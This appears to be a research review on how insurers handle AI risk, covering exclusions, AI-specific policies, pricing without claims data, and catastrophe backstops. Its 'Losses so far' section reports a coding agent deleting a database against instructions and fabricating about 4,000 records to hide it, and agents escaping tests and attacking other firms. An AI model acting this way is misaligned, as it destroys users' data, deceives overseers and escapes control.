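It is much easier to find out which insurers have asked for AI exclusions than which use them. The newsletter P&C Insurance Executive Intelligence lists AIG, Great American, Hamilton and Philadelphia Indemnity among those that filed their own clauses with state regulators. Trout and colleagues say regulators have approved over 80% of such clauses, and cite a report in The Information that Berkshire Hathaway and Chubb were among the companies that won approval. But an approved clause may never appear in a policy. AIG told the Financial Times that it had no plans to use its exclusions for now, according to the blog Smart Insurance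 AI (2026).

The evidence on how widely insurers use AI exclusions comes from people's impressions, which changed during the year. In April, John Farley of the broker Gallagher said in Business Insurance's *Insurers, brokers adjust as AI exclusions emerge* that "a few carriers" were starting to adopt the ISO clauses. In July, Alana McMullin, a lawyer who specialises in insurance disputes, told Jergler that more insurers were filing to use the clauses, but that nobody would know how widely insurers applied them until policies came up for renewal. By November, Lucas (2026) reported in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies.

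Erin Kenneally, who runs a company that supplies underwriters with evidence for pricing AI risk, went further the same month, saying that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it (reported in Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). She has a commercial reason to say so, but the direction she describes fits the other accounts.

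Rosanes reports that Willis, a large broker, found an even faster change in professional liability insurance, where insurers moved from silence about AI to either explicit cover or absolute exclusions between January 2025 and January 2026. This is hard to reconcile with his own report in September that most policies were silent. Perhaps professional liability changed earlier than other lines, or Willis was describing only the insurers that had acted.

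Nearly all one-year general liability policies have come up for renewal since the ISO clauses took effect, so insurers that have not added an exclusion have already passed up a chance to do so. Insurance Insider reported in June that a softening liability market was making insurers reluctant to exclude AI, probably because they could lose customers to rivals by removing cover.

### No sign of a discount

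A customer who gives up cover should in principle pay less. If insurers had been charging each of the thousand firms in the earlier example the full $10,900 for independent failures as part of its ordinary policy, an exclusion should cut its premium by about that amount.

Verisk's description of the three clauses does not mention any such discount, and no insurer or broker appears to have announced one. If there is no discount, the most likely reason is that insurers were charging nothing for AI. They set prices mainly from the past few years' claims, very few of which had been connected to AI.

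Insurers might instead keep the money they save through an exclusion, particularly if customers do not notice the exclusion and so do not ask for a lower price. When prices are changing for other reasons, customers also cannot tell how the exclusion affected theirs. Insurers could settle the question by comparing the renewals of similar customers with and without the exclusion, but they have not published such a comparison.

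Kevin Kalinich, who leads Aon's work on intangible assets and is one of Trout's co-authors, told a US Senate committee in July 2025 that insurers usually charge extra for clauses that add AI cover (Kalinich, 2025). If customers pay to add AI cover but save nothing by giving it up, insurers were probably charging close to nothing for it before.

### What insurers and customers will argue about

John Doyle, Marsh's chief executive, objects to broad exclusions partly because of how AI losses happen. His colleague Nick Studer told investors in October that some AI risks are developments of familiar ones, and that in those cases it would be "impossible to unbundle" AI from the chain of events that led to the loss. Saini reports that Studer's second category was gaps in existing products, which insurers could fill. Studer was not certain that any AI risk was entirely new.

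Chubb's *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI* similarly tells customers that many AI incidents will look like ordinary claims for fraud, negligent advice, discrimination or injury, and calls AI "a multiplier of existing insured perils". Chubb is also one of the companies with approval to exclude AI, but it may only want the option, as AIG seems to.

Marsh has an interest in this argument, because its clients would lose cover and might blame their broker. Still, the difficulty is real, as an example in *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) illustrates. A badly adjusted AI camera system on a production line passes a batch of defective goods, so one error leads to thousands of identical claims. Lyons uses the example to explain why insurers worry about AI, but it also shows how the ISO wording could be disputed. The camera system produces no text or pictures, so the manufacturer could argue that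 it is not generative AI. The insurer could reply that the definition includes "responses", and that "pass" is a response.

Lawyers who advise policyholders are preparing for AI exclusions. A law firm's advice, published on Mondaq in April, compared these exclusions with insurers' earlier efforts to exclude pollution and cyber losses and suggested that customers review their policies before renewal. The law firm Fenwick suggests that customers negotiate their own wording or set up a captive, an insurance company that a business owns to insure itself.

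Keeping policies silent does not avoid disputes either, and Trout and colleagues describe silent cover as a legal battle waiting to happen. Under a silent policy, insurer and policyholder argue about whether the old wording covers an AI loss. Under an exclusion, they argue about whether AI caused the loss, and settling that may require technical records that nobody kept. Trout and colleagues say that without proper logs it is often impossible to tell whether the underlying model made an error or the customer set it up badly.

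### Policies that name AI

Munich Re has insured AI performance since 2018, but most other AI insurance products are less than two years old. Leung and colleagues list the main ones.

| Product | Launched | Published limit | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re aiSure | 2018 | – | Backs a seller's guarantee of how well its AI will perform |
| AXA XL generative AI clause | October 2024 | – | Adds generative AI to a cyber policy |
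| Armilla | April 2025 | $25 million | Liability for AI errors |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company | July 2025 | $50 million | Liability for failures of AI agents |
| Coalition deepfake clause | December 2025 | – | Cost of responding to a deepfake |
| Testudo | January 2026 | – | AI liability for mid-sized firms |
| HSB | March 2026 | – | AI liability for small businesses |

Armilla and several of the other new firms design and sell policies, but established insurers, often in the Lloyd's market, carry the risk. Chaucer and Axis, for example, carry it for Armilla.

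Unlike the liability policies, Munich Re's product insures a performance guarantee. Suppose a company guarantees customers that its software will catch 95% of stolen credit cards. If the rate falls to 90%, the company pays the compensation it promised and Munich Re reimburses it. Nobody has to prove negligence, because the guarantee specifies a detection rate. That makes the risk easier to price, but the method only suits systems whose performance a customer can measure.

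Buyers must show insurers much more about their systems than they would for an ordinary liability policy. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company links its cover to an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1. According to Trout and colleagues, a firm must meet set scores in tests that outsiders repeat every quarter and install specific safeguards, such as filters that check an AI system's answers against source documents. Other insurers rely more on paperwork. Aon says underwriters expect records of model testing, evidence of who is responsible for AI, checks on suppliers, protection against data leaks and an analysis of what would happen if the AI failed. Kalinich also mentions audit trails.

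None of these insurers appears to publish its premiums. Trout and colleagues call the standalone products expensive, in short supply and often narrow. They estimate that the limits are a tenth to a hundredth of what the largest users of AI will need. A company that wants $5 billion of cover would today find at most $50 million of it in a single policy.

Clauses that add AI to existing policies can provide more cover, because cyber and professional liability insurers have far more capacity than the specialists. The news summary *Gallagher Re* (2026) reports the reinsurance broker's view that AI liability cover may first grow alongside cyber insurance. But Aon warns that some AI clauses add exclusions or reduce existing cover.

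Policies that name AI may not specify whether they cover one of its largest risks, the failure of a model provider. Three companies provide the models behind over 80% of business deployments, so a fault at one of them could cause losses for thousands of customers at once. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude these losses. Leung and colleagues found, however, that the public descriptions of several AI policies neither include nor exclude such a failure, and they found no product that covers its combined effect across many insurers' customers. The contracts may be clearer, but if they are not, an insurer could have priced each customer's own errors carefully and charged nothing for a provider's failure that affects many customers at once.

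### Cover for the AI developers themselves

The companies that build the leading models have had trouble buying enough insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks with Aon's help. Another person who knew the policy told the newspaper that the real figure was much lower. By both accounts, the cover was far less than OpenAI would need if it lost the largest lawsuits against it. The higher figure is close to the few hundred million dollars that Trout thought a few insurers might sell to a leading developer.

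The newspaper also said that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle claims, and that OpenAI had discussed setting up a captive insurer. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Underwriting Brake* (2026), an online digest of other publications, similarly reported in May 2026 that the largest AI companies could not buy the coverage limits they wanted and that some were thinking of insuring themselves.

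A captive transfers little risk to anyone else. If OpenAI put $1 billion into one and then lost a $1 billion lawsuit, OpenAI's owners would bear the whole loss unless the captive had bought reinsurance. A captive can still be useful because it sets money aside for claims and gives the company direct access to reinsurers.

The settlements so far explain why insurers are cautious. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. OpenAI's reported $300 million of coverage would have paid a fifth of that, and only if the policy included copyright claims. Insurers also routinely refuse to pay for deliberate wrongdoing, which authors often allege when a company copies their books. A developer might therefore be unable to insure its largest legal costs even if insurers had plenty of capacity.

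Insurers may worry more about many losses at once than about the size of any single loss. Leung and colleagues cite Kalinich, who told the Financial Times that insurers might absorb a very large loss at one company but could not readily price a model provider's mistake that harmed many of their customers together. An insurer that covers both a developer and the firms that use its models would face both kinds of loss from the same fault.

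### Losses so far

Lawsuits over AI are growing quickly from a low base. Trout and colleagues report that US consumers filed about 800 in 2025, up 140%, which implies about 330 in 2024. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) reports that generative AI lawsuits rose 978% between 2021 and 2025, citing a study by Gallagher Re with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Testudo, which sells AI cover. Little generative AI was in commercial use in 2021, so a large percentage increase was almost inevitable.

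The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company compared an index of AI incidents with an index of AI usage from 2023 to 2025. Incidents doubled each year, while usage grew about 4.5 times a year. Over two years, incidents quadrupled and usage grew about twentyfold, so incidents per use fell by about 80%. Trout and colleagues caution that the data are noisy and cover a short period. Even if the trend is right, insurers pay for the total number of incidents, which kept doubling.

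Some of the individual losses are large:

- In 2024 criminals used deepfake video calls to persuade an employee of the engineering firm Arup to send them about $25 million.
- In 2025 a Florida jury found the carmaker Tesla partly liable for a crash that involved its Autopilot system, at a cost of more than $240 million.
- The solar company Wolf River Electric is suing Google for at least $110 million because, it says, Google's AI search summaries published false claims about it.
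- Families have brought a growing number of wrongful death lawsuits over chatbots, and Trout and colleagues think each could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars.

In 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's database despite an instruction to change nothing, then invented about 4,000 records to hide the deletion. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had escaped controlled tests and attacked other companies without instruction, as Saini reported.

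Few of these cases have a public account of the insurance. Rosanes says that a claim for a loss like the Arup fraud could fall under crime, cyber or social-engineering cover, and that the parties would probably argue over whether the employee paid voluntarily. A company attacked by an escaped agent could probably claim on its own cyber policy, and its insurer could then try to recover the money from the developer. No insurer appears to have reported paying for any of the 2026 incidents.

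Surveys suggest that insurers pay smaller AI claims. *AI-related claims emerge, policy wordings yet to change* (Souter, 2026) reports that one in five people in a survey of the insurance industry had a client with an AI-related loss, and that insurance covered just over half of these losses in full. Very few firms had AI insurance at the time, so most of the money must have come from policies that did not name AI. Insurers are thus already paying for this "silent" cover, and they have been treating the cost as part of their ordinary claims.

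The losses have not visibly changed prices. Doyle told investors that there had been "very limited claim activity to date". Cyber prices fell or stayed flat for most of 2026, and liability prices worldwide rose only 1% in the third quarter. Policy wording has changed, however. ISO's exclusions took effect in January 2026, before the agents' attacks became public and without any large insured AI loss. Insurers therefore acted early by removing cover, much as they did with viruses, but have not yet visibly raised the price of the cover that remains.

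### How much is silent, excluded or priced

The 90% estimate covers only the risk that insurers carry, so it leaves out the risk they have excluded. Suppose AI agents create $100 million of expected losses that business insurance would normally pay for. If insurers have excluded $20 million of this, and 90% of the remaining $80 million is silent, then $72 million is silent and policies that name AI cover the other $8 million.

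Nobody has published the share that insurers exclude, so the $20 million is a guess. Silent cover would be about $86 million if the excluded amount were $5 million, and $63 million if it were $30 million. Silent cover is therefore by far the largest category unless the Aon figure is badly wrong or exclusions have spread much faster than brokers report. The share also varies widely by type of loss.

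| Kind of loss | Usual treatment at the end of 2026 | Do insurers charge for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attacks that use AI | Covered by cyber policies, increasingly by name | Yes, as part of the price of cyber cover |
| Injury, damage or libel caused by generative AI | Silent, with exclusions spreading | Rarely |
| Bad advice or costly mistakes by an AI system | Silent in most professional liability policies, excluded in some, named in a few | Only in the policies that name it |
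| One model provider's failure harming many firms | Silent or excluded, even in AI policies | No sign of it |

Only policies that name AI could carry an adequate price for AI's own errors. Outsiders cannot judge whether those prices are adequate, because insurers keep the premiums private and most of the products are too new to have a record of claims.

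## Whether AI risk can be priced without a history of claims

Insurers have had to price the new AI policies with almost no claims data. They will eventually have enough claims to price everyday AI errors, which are fairly frequent and mostly unrelated to one another. They will still lack the data to price a disaster that hits many customers together, because even decades without one are weak evidence of how likely it is.

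### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose a disaster has the same chance, p, of happening in any year. The chance that n years pass without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual 95% standard, a clean record rules out any value of p that would have made the record less than 5% likely. The largest value that remains is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

ChatGPT appeared about four years ago. Four years without a catastrophe are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a yearly chance of catastrophe as high as 53%. Thirty such years, roughly the age of cyber insurance, would lower that limit to 9.5%. An insurer would need about 300 years without a catastrophe to rule out a yearly chance above 1% at the same confidence.

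Nobody thinks the real chance is 53%, but an insurer that believes it is 1% must have some other basis for that figure, such as an engineering study or expert opinion.

The risk of everyday errors is much easier to estimate. If errors at a thousand insured firms occur independently, four years of cover provide 4,000 separate observations. An insurer that saw 40 claims could put the yearly chance of a claim between about 0.7% and 1.4%. If a single cause would affect all the firms at once, four years provide only four observations, however many firms the insurer covers.

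These calculations assume that the risk stays the same, but AI changes too quickly for that. At the current pace, the length of the tasks that AI agents can finish alone grows eightfold during a one-year policy. Trout and colleagues estimate that developers build, release and learn from an AI system in about eight months, compared with ten years for a car and fifty for a nuclear power station. If only the current generation of models counted as evidence, eight clean months could not rule out a yearly chance of 99%. Older records still have some value, since new models share methods and weaknesses with old ones, but nobody knows how much to discount them.

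No systematic claims history exists for the failures of AI agents, so researchers who need numbers now have to assume some of them. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) assumes a cost of failure for each scenario. It uses cyber claims and records of software failures to check that these costs are plausible, but not to estimate how often failures happen.

### Test results in place of claims

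Trout and colleagues propose to replace the missing history with tests of each customer's system. Their formula is

premium = severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Suppose a bank's AI agent answers a million customer questions a year. The figures below are invented, and the third row adds the share of failures that lead to claims, which has no separate term in the formula.

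| Step | Where the insurer gets the figure | Figure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Records of AI use | 1,000,000 answers | |
| Probability of failure | Tests on realistic questions | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 failures |
| Failures that lead to a claim | Guesswork | 1 in 100 | 10 claims |
| Severity | Similar claims without AI | $5,000 each | $50,000 |
| System | Audit of safeguards | × 0.8 | $40,000 |
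| Sector | Judgement about finance | × 1.5 | $60,000 |
| Accumulation | Judgement | × 1.25 | $75,000 |
| Expenses and profit | The insurer's accounts | ÷ 0.75 | $100,000 |

Insurers usually measure exposure by a firm's revenue or size. Trout and colleagues prefer to measure it by AI usage, because a firm that occasionally summarises documents is far less exposed than a firm of the same size whose agents handle every sale. They suggest that insurers get usage data from the model providers, much as some motor insurers collect driving data.

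Insurers can estimate how often an AI agent will fail by testing it on realistic tasks. Deliberate attacks suggest how large a loss could be, for example if testers can make the agent leak customers' data or move money. Insurers can also use figures from ordinary claims, since a chatbot's bad financial advice may cost about as much to settle as a human adviser's.

The adjustment for safeguards lowers premiums for protections whose effect is hard to measure. Some defences against malicious instructions hidden in web pages or emails separate the agent's commands from the data it reads. Others try to detect suspicious text, but a clever attacker can get past them. Trout and colleagues want premiums to reflect this difference. They note that cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for good security and that nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40%.

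The great advantage of tests over claims is that an insurer can run thousands of them in days. If 10,000 trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is probably below 0.03%. That still allows up to 300 failures in a million answers, but it is a much tighter limit than four years without a claim would provide.

Accumulation is the weakest step. Trout and colleagues say it carries the greatest uncertainty, though they think the risk is currently low or manageable through exclusions. In the earlier thousand-firm example, a shared cause of failure raised the premium tenfold. If the bank's insurer multiplied by 10 instead of 1.25, the premium would be $800,000. Running 10,000 tests on one agent does not help the insurer choose between the two multipliers, because all the tests use the same underlying model on the same day.

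The model may also change after the test. In 2025 OpenAI made GPT-4o more flattering, then reversed the change a week later because the model was endorsing users' delusions. A firm that had tested its GPT-4o chatbot a month earlier could not have found the problem.

Pricing AI risk without a history of claims works best for narrow systems. Ge and Zhu (2023), in *AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System*, priced cover for software that diagnoses COVID-19. They multiplied the number of patients by the loss from each error, then added a charge for the system's unpredictability, which should shrink as people understand the system better. A wrong diagnosis has a fairly clear cost. If a healthy worker who earns $250 a day isolates for ten days and gets 20% less done at home, the error costs $500. An AI system read a scan in 0.744 minutes on average, against 3.623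 for a doctor, so a faulty system could misdiagnose patients about five times as fast as a bad doctor.

A general-purpose agent can make too many kinds of mistake for such a calculation. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), a simulation of firms adopting AI, converts agents' test results into money by multiplying them by 3.35, and also tries values from 3.00 to 3.70. An insurer would have to estimate that multiplier from the claims history it lacks.

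### What the incident index measures

The closest measure to an industry-wide claims rate comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which compared AI incidents with AI usage. It found that incidents per use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025, because its incident index grew about 100% a year while its usage index grew about 350% a year.

The incident index averages four series: reports in a public database, lawsuits, and figures from OpenAI and from Anthropic on harmful content and banned accounts. The usage index combines numbers of users, messages, computation and business spending, and gives business spending double weight. Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio while leaving out one or two series at a time, and it fell in 44 of 45 versions. The exception used only the two companies' figures, which are missing for much of 2023.

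That consistency eases concern about the choice of series, but doubts remain about what they measure. Trout and colleagues concede that the incident index mixes harms that happened, harms that companies prevented and harms alleged in court. A company that spends more on catching misuse reports more of it, even if its product is becoming safer. Journalists may stop reporting failures once they become routine. Most of the usage is by consumers, while insurers mainly cover businesses. There are also only three yearly figures.

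Only one of their comparisons uses incident and usage data from the same company. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and its daily messages 5.8-fold, so the ratio of moderation figures to messages fell by about 12%. This is much less than 80%, although it covers one year instead of two and may understate the improvement if OpenAI became better at detecting misuse.

If the index is roughly right, insurers have good reason to charge by usage. An insurer that had fixed its price per customer in 2023 would have faced nearly four times as many incidents for the same premium by 2025, if its customers were typical. One that had fixed its price per use would have collected about five times as much premium for each incident. But the index counts a wrong refund and a death equally. If the average incident had become five times as expensive over the same period, the expected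 cost per use would not have fallen.

### Whether test scores predict losses

No published study appears to compare AI systems' test scores with the claims that insurers later paid on them. It may be too early for one because few firms have had AI policies long enough. Insurers also keep their claims private.

*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compares five standard safety tests. The scoring method affected the results more than the choice of questions did, and the rankings of models in the middle of the table were unstable. An insurer that gave a discount for ranking fifth instead of ninth might be rewarding the choice of scoring method.

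*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that a failure rate means little without knowing how often the situation arises. Suppose a chatbot mishandles 1% of questions about drug doses and 1% of questions about rare poisons. If drug doses come up in one conversation in 100 and rare poisons in one in 100,000, a million conversations will contain about 100 mishandled questions about drug doses and probably none about rare poisons. Data on customers' usage could correct for this. Tests designed around one customer's tasks, which Trout and colleagues recommend for pricing, avoid part of the problem.

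Car crash tests are an encouraging precedent. American insurers fund an institute that crashes new cars and publishes ratings. The risk of serious injury or death in a rollover was 27% lower in cars from the model years 2010 to 2016 than in those from 1995 to 1999, and Trout and colleagues credit much of the fall to design changes that the ratings prompted. But researchers have time to check these ratings against real injuries because cars stay on the road for years, whereas developers may withdraw an AI model before the first lawsuits about it are over.

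Evidence from cyber insurance is weaker. The quarter of cyber insurers with the lowest loss ratios did much better than the market, and Trout and colleagues attribute part of the gap to security checks and help for customers. But sorting insurers by loss ratio would produce a gap even if the differences were entirely luck. They also cite a survey of German businesses in which cyber losses rose about 70% over four years for insured firms and about 250% across the economy. Insurers may have made customers safer, or safer firms may have been more likely to buy insurance.

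Insurers could test whether scores predict claims by recording each customer's score and waiting. Suppose an insurer has a thousand customers with an average 1% chance of a claim each year, and the half with better scores is half as risky as the other half. It would expect about three claims a year from the safer half and seven from the riskier half, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It would need about five years to be reasonably sure, and the tests and the models would have changed by then. Ten insurers of that size would need about six months if they pooled their records. This is a strong argument for the shared database that Trout and colleagues want, at least for everyday errors.

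### How underwriters price odds they do not know

Economists call a risk ambiguous when its probability is uncertain. *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993) brings together surveys of how American insurance professionals price such risks.

*Pricing Insurance and Warranties* (Hogarth and Kunreuther, 1992) analyses in detail a survey in which actuaries priced a warranty on a computer part that cost $100 to repair. The maker had sold 100,000 units. The table shows the median price per unit when all experts agreed that the chance of failure was 1%, and when 1% was a best estimate that experts disputed.

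| | Units fail independently | All units fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Price if experts agree on 1% | $1.05 | $1.22 |
| Price if experts dispute it | $2.00 | $11.11 |

Disputed odds doubled the price actuaries set for insuring independent failures and raised their price for a shared failure ninefold. The total loss could not exceed $10 million, which most insurers can afford, so the cost of capital explains little of the increase. Only 14 to 22 actuaries answered each version. Six others, all given ambiguous odds, refused to insure the risk.

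Underwriters also asked for more when the risk was uncertain, though the increase was smaller. For a leaking underground tank with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss, they asked $17,500 when both the chance and the cost were known and $32,300 when both were uncertain. An insurer can charge for ambiguity several times, because the actuary may raise the estimate, the underwriter may raise it again without knowing the actuary already has, and the reinsurer may add its own margin. Kunreuther and colleagues suggest that actuaries should tell underwriters how much they have added.

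Interviews with reinsurers suggested that their response to ambiguity depends on its source. They would usually sell cover at a higher price if experts disagreed about a probability or the risk was merely unfamiliar, but they tended to refuse at any price if they suspected that someone was hiding something important or doubted the quality of the information. Trustworthy tests could therefore help AI insurance even if they didn't predict claims very accurately, because reinsurers might then overcharge for a risk they would otherwise reject. This also makes unstable safety scores more damaging, since they give reinsurers a reason to doubt the information.

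Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, told insurers that two advisers either agreed on a 1% chance of damage, agreed on a range from 0.5% to 2%, or gave separate estimates of 0.5% and 2%. Premiums were 25% to 30% higher on average when the advisers gave a range or disagreed than when they agreed on 1%. For floods and hurricanes, insurers charged more when the advisers disagreed than when they agreed on a range.

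That increase is easy to misread, because an insurer that simply averaged 0.5% and 2% would get 1.25% and charge 25% more even if it did not dislike uncertainty. The 1993 surveys avoid this problem because they gave respondents a best estimate. However, all of these answers are about imaginary contracts, and only 9% of the reinsurers who received the questionnaire returned a valid response.

Hogarth and Kunreuther (1989), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Insurance*, also found the gap between sellers and buyers that Katzman suggested as one reason insurers stopped selling pollution cover. Dislike of ambiguity was strongest for unlikely losses, which include an AI catastrophe.

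In real markets, insurers have often charged far too little for uncertain risks, as they did for pollution, terrorism and early ransomware. Their behavior probably differs from the survey results because survey respondents were told the odds were disputed and had no competitors. In a market, an insurer may not notice the risk, and a rival with a lower estimate can take its customers. Uncertainty could therefore make AI cover too cheap while insurers ignore the risk or compete for business, and hard to buy at any price once a loss draws their attention to the risk. Pollution insurance went from too cheap to hard to buy within about three years.

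### Where private insurance stops

In 1982 the economist Baruch Berliner listed conditions that make a risk insurable, which Leung and colleagues condense to six. Everyday AI errors meet most of them reasonably well, but the failure of a model provider does not.

| Condition | Everyday AI errors | Failure of a major model provider |
|---|---|---|
| Losses happen by chance | Mostly | Mostly, unless someone attacks the provider |
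| Insurers can estimate how likely and how large they are | Partly, through tests | Hardly |
| Losses are independent | Mostly | No |
| The largest loss has a limit | Yes | On each policy, but thousands may pay at once |
| Both sides can accept the price | Probably | Doubtful |
| Losses are not deliberate, and insurance does not encourage carelessness | Mostly, with audits | Customers' insurers cannot make the provider careful |

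Leung and colleagues argue that dependence on a few model providers is the only new obstacle here. They consider two other hard cases more familiar. A firm that lies about its AI products is acting deliberately, and insurers have never covered deliberate acts. An agent that can read private data, take in untrusted material and send messages outside the firm is so easy to hijack that its owner should redesign it before anyone insures it.

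Agents depend on three main model providers and get about 60% of their computing from three cloud companies. The danger is reduced somewhat because, according to Trout and colleagues, most application developers keep a backup with another provider, and each provider runs several different models. But a backup does not help if every provider's models share a weakness, such as being fooled by the same trick.

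Losses may also be heavy-tailed, which means very large ones are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Suppose each year brings a 10% chance of an AI loss above $10 million, a 1% chance of one above $100 million and a 0.1% chance of one above $1 billion, and that the pattern continues. Losses between $10 million and $100 million then add about $2.3 million a year to the expected total. Losses between $100 million and $1 billion add the same amount, and so does every tenfold step after that. In four years an insurer has about a one-in-three chance of seeing a loss above $10 million and a 0.4% chance of seeing one above $1 billion. A price based on its claims over those years would therefore probably be too low.

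If a loss ten times larger were a fifth as likely instead of a tenth, each tenfold increase in size would add twice as much to expected losses as the one before, and the rarest losses would make up most of the total. Selling more policies would not help an insurer that offered unlimited cover, since one huge claim could exceed all its premiums. Insurers respond by capping cover at low amounts, which protects them but leaves the largest losses with customers and victims.

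The judgment-proof problem also limits how much cover developers will buy. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer's owners can lose at most $10 billion, so their expected loss is $10 million a year. Even a premium that only matched the expected harm would be a hundred times what the cover is worth to them.

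The $50 billion boundary for societal-scale losses is only a rule of thumb. Trout and colleagues expect losses in the low tens of billions to strain private insurers without exceeding their capacity. But these figures are for total damage, and insurers pay only for the insured part. The CrowdStrike outage cost the United States tens of billions of dollars, yet insurers paid at most about $1.5 billion. American property and liability insurers also hold many times $50 billion in capital. The boundary depends on how much of that capital its owners will risk on one poorly understood cause, and that amount could change.

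### A mutual, compulsory cover or the state

The main proposals for losses beyond ordinary insurance can work together. A law could require AI developers to buy catastrophe cover, a mutual they own could sell it, and the government could pay for losses above the mutual's limit.

Trout and colleagues favour a mutual insurer modelled on the one American nuclear operators own. Each member would pay for the others' accidents, so it would have a reason to demand good safety practices from them and to share the cost of safety research. Members also understand the technology better than outside underwriters.

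But if five developers each committed $2 billion, the mutual could pay only $10 billion, a fifth of the amount at which societal-scale losses begin. It would have few members to share the risk, and a weakness common to all their models could produce claims against every member at once. After a disaster, investors might abandon the whole industry just when the mutual needed more money. Kunreuther and colleagues add that mutuals are hard to form because each firm tends to think it is the safest and doesn't want to subsidise the others. AI developers also compete fiercely, and one may hesitate to let an insurer it shares with its rivals inspect its unreleased models.

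Compulsory cover would deal with developers' lack of interest in insuring losses they could never pay. Trout argues that a law should require cover only for catastrophes, encourage a specialist insurer or mutual, and forbid developers to use captives. The law can leave out lesser harms because customers who get bad answers can switch to another product, which already gives the developer a reason to improve, while strangers hurt in a disaster have no such influence. A developer using a captive would be insuring itself, which would defeat the purpose.

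Buying insurance can also make a firm less careful, because someone else will pay for its losses. Trout's case therefore depends on the insurer reducing risk by more than the cover increases it, through inspections, conditions and prices that reflect safety. It is doubtful that an insurer could set such prices for a leading developer, because so little is known about the odds of a catastrophe. A requirement to buy insurance can also fail because nobody sells the cover, as happened with pollution in the 1980s. Strict enforcement would in effect let insurers decide who could build advanced AI, while accepting small policies would let developers comply without insuring the largest losses.

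A state backstop is the only proposal that could pay for losses of hundreds of billions of dollars. Governments would probably have to help victims anyway, so Trout and colleagues argue that governments should agree on the terms beforehand and ask for something in return, such as security requirements or fees. Governments could also give insurers summaries of classified tests, for example on whether a model helps people make biological weapons. In 1993, Kunreuther and colleagues suggested a similar arrangement for earthquakes and leaking tanks, with a deductible, then private insurance, then the state. They expected insurers to cover ambiguous risks more readily if their losses were capped.

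The usual objection to government insurance is that governments charge too little for it. Price-Anderson's fees did not depend on safety, and insurers pay nothing in advance for cover under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. Kunreuther and colleagues cite an estimate that American state funds for leaking fuel tanks charged about a tenth of what commercial insurers would have. Insurers' dislike of ambiguity may explain part of that gap, and nobody can tell how much of it was a subsidy.

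Trout intends his fee for large training runs to answer this objection. The surveyed experts would estimate the probabilities of various disasters, and a government agency would estimate their costs. If a disaster would cost $100 billion and the experts put its chance at 1 in 10,000 for a given run, the fee would be $10 million.

The Bayesian Truth Serum is a scoring method meant to keep the experts honest. Suppose 40% of them say the risk is above 1 in 10,000, but on average they had predicted that only 25% would. Those who gave that answer earn a bonus because it is 1.6 times as common as expected. The others lose money, because 60% gave their answer when 75% were expected to. The method works because people who hold a view usually think it is more common than others do, so they expect their true opinion to turn out surprisingly common and have a reason to report it.

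Developers would take part in the survey because they know the most about their own models, but they would want low fees. Trout proposes to ignore a developer's own answers when setting its fee, to fill most of the survey with independent experts, and to fine collusion heavily. The fees would help pay for safety research.

The method rewards experts for honesty, but honest experts can still be wrong. Nobody has repeated experience of AI catastrophes to correct their estimates against, so the state would be relying on opinion in place of the claims history that insurers lack. Trout himself says the method needs more testing. A yearly survey would also go out of date as quickly as a yearly insurance policy. Trout acknowledges that a government destroyed by a disaster could not compensate people, whatever fee it had charged.

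The legal scholar Gabriel Weil would instead have courts impose extra damages when a smaller accident shows that a developer had risked an uninsurable one. This would need no survey or fund, and insurers could observe the cost in actual judgments. Trout objects that courts would have to guess how closely the accident was related to the catastrophe, that the awards might be unconstitutional, and that developers might spend the money on better lawyers. The approach also depends on a revealing accident happening before the catastrophe. The main advantage of Trout's fee is that it would not have to wait for one, but its accuracy would be just as hard to check.

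## Whether a shortage of reinsurance would warn of systemic AI risk

Experts' estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe are hard to check, so a market signal that changed before the disaster would be useful. That signal would most likely come from reinsurers, who see the business of many insurers at once.

Suppose ten insurers each cover a thousand firms for $1 million per firm, and 300 of each insurer's firms depend on the same AI provider. If that provider failed, each insurer could lose $300 million. A reinsurer that had agreed to pay half of every claim at all ten could lose $1.5 billion. The reinsurer can see more of this shared risk than any one insurer can, and it could lose more, so it should be the first to raise its price or refuse cover. The insurers would then sell less AI cover. A shortage of reinsurance should appear before a shortage of insurance, and perhaps before the disaster.

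The argument that a shortage of reinsurance would warn of systemic AI risk holds only if reinsurers bear much of the loss, can see it building up, act before it happens and rarely cut back for unrelated reasons. The evidence for these assumptions is uneven.

### What reinsurers can see

Reinsurers bear much of the loss in cyber insurance. S&P Global Ratings calls cyber one of the most heavily reinsured lines and expects reinsurers to absorb most of its accumulation risk. Reinsurers pass only a limited part of that risk on to other reinsurers.

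It is less clear whether reinsurers can see AI risk building up. The reinsurer in the example can add up its $1.5 billion only if the ten insurers know which AI provider each customer uses and pass that information on. Trout and colleagues urge reinsurers to start tracking AI exposure across their business and to commission models of AI catastrophes, which suggests that few do so now.

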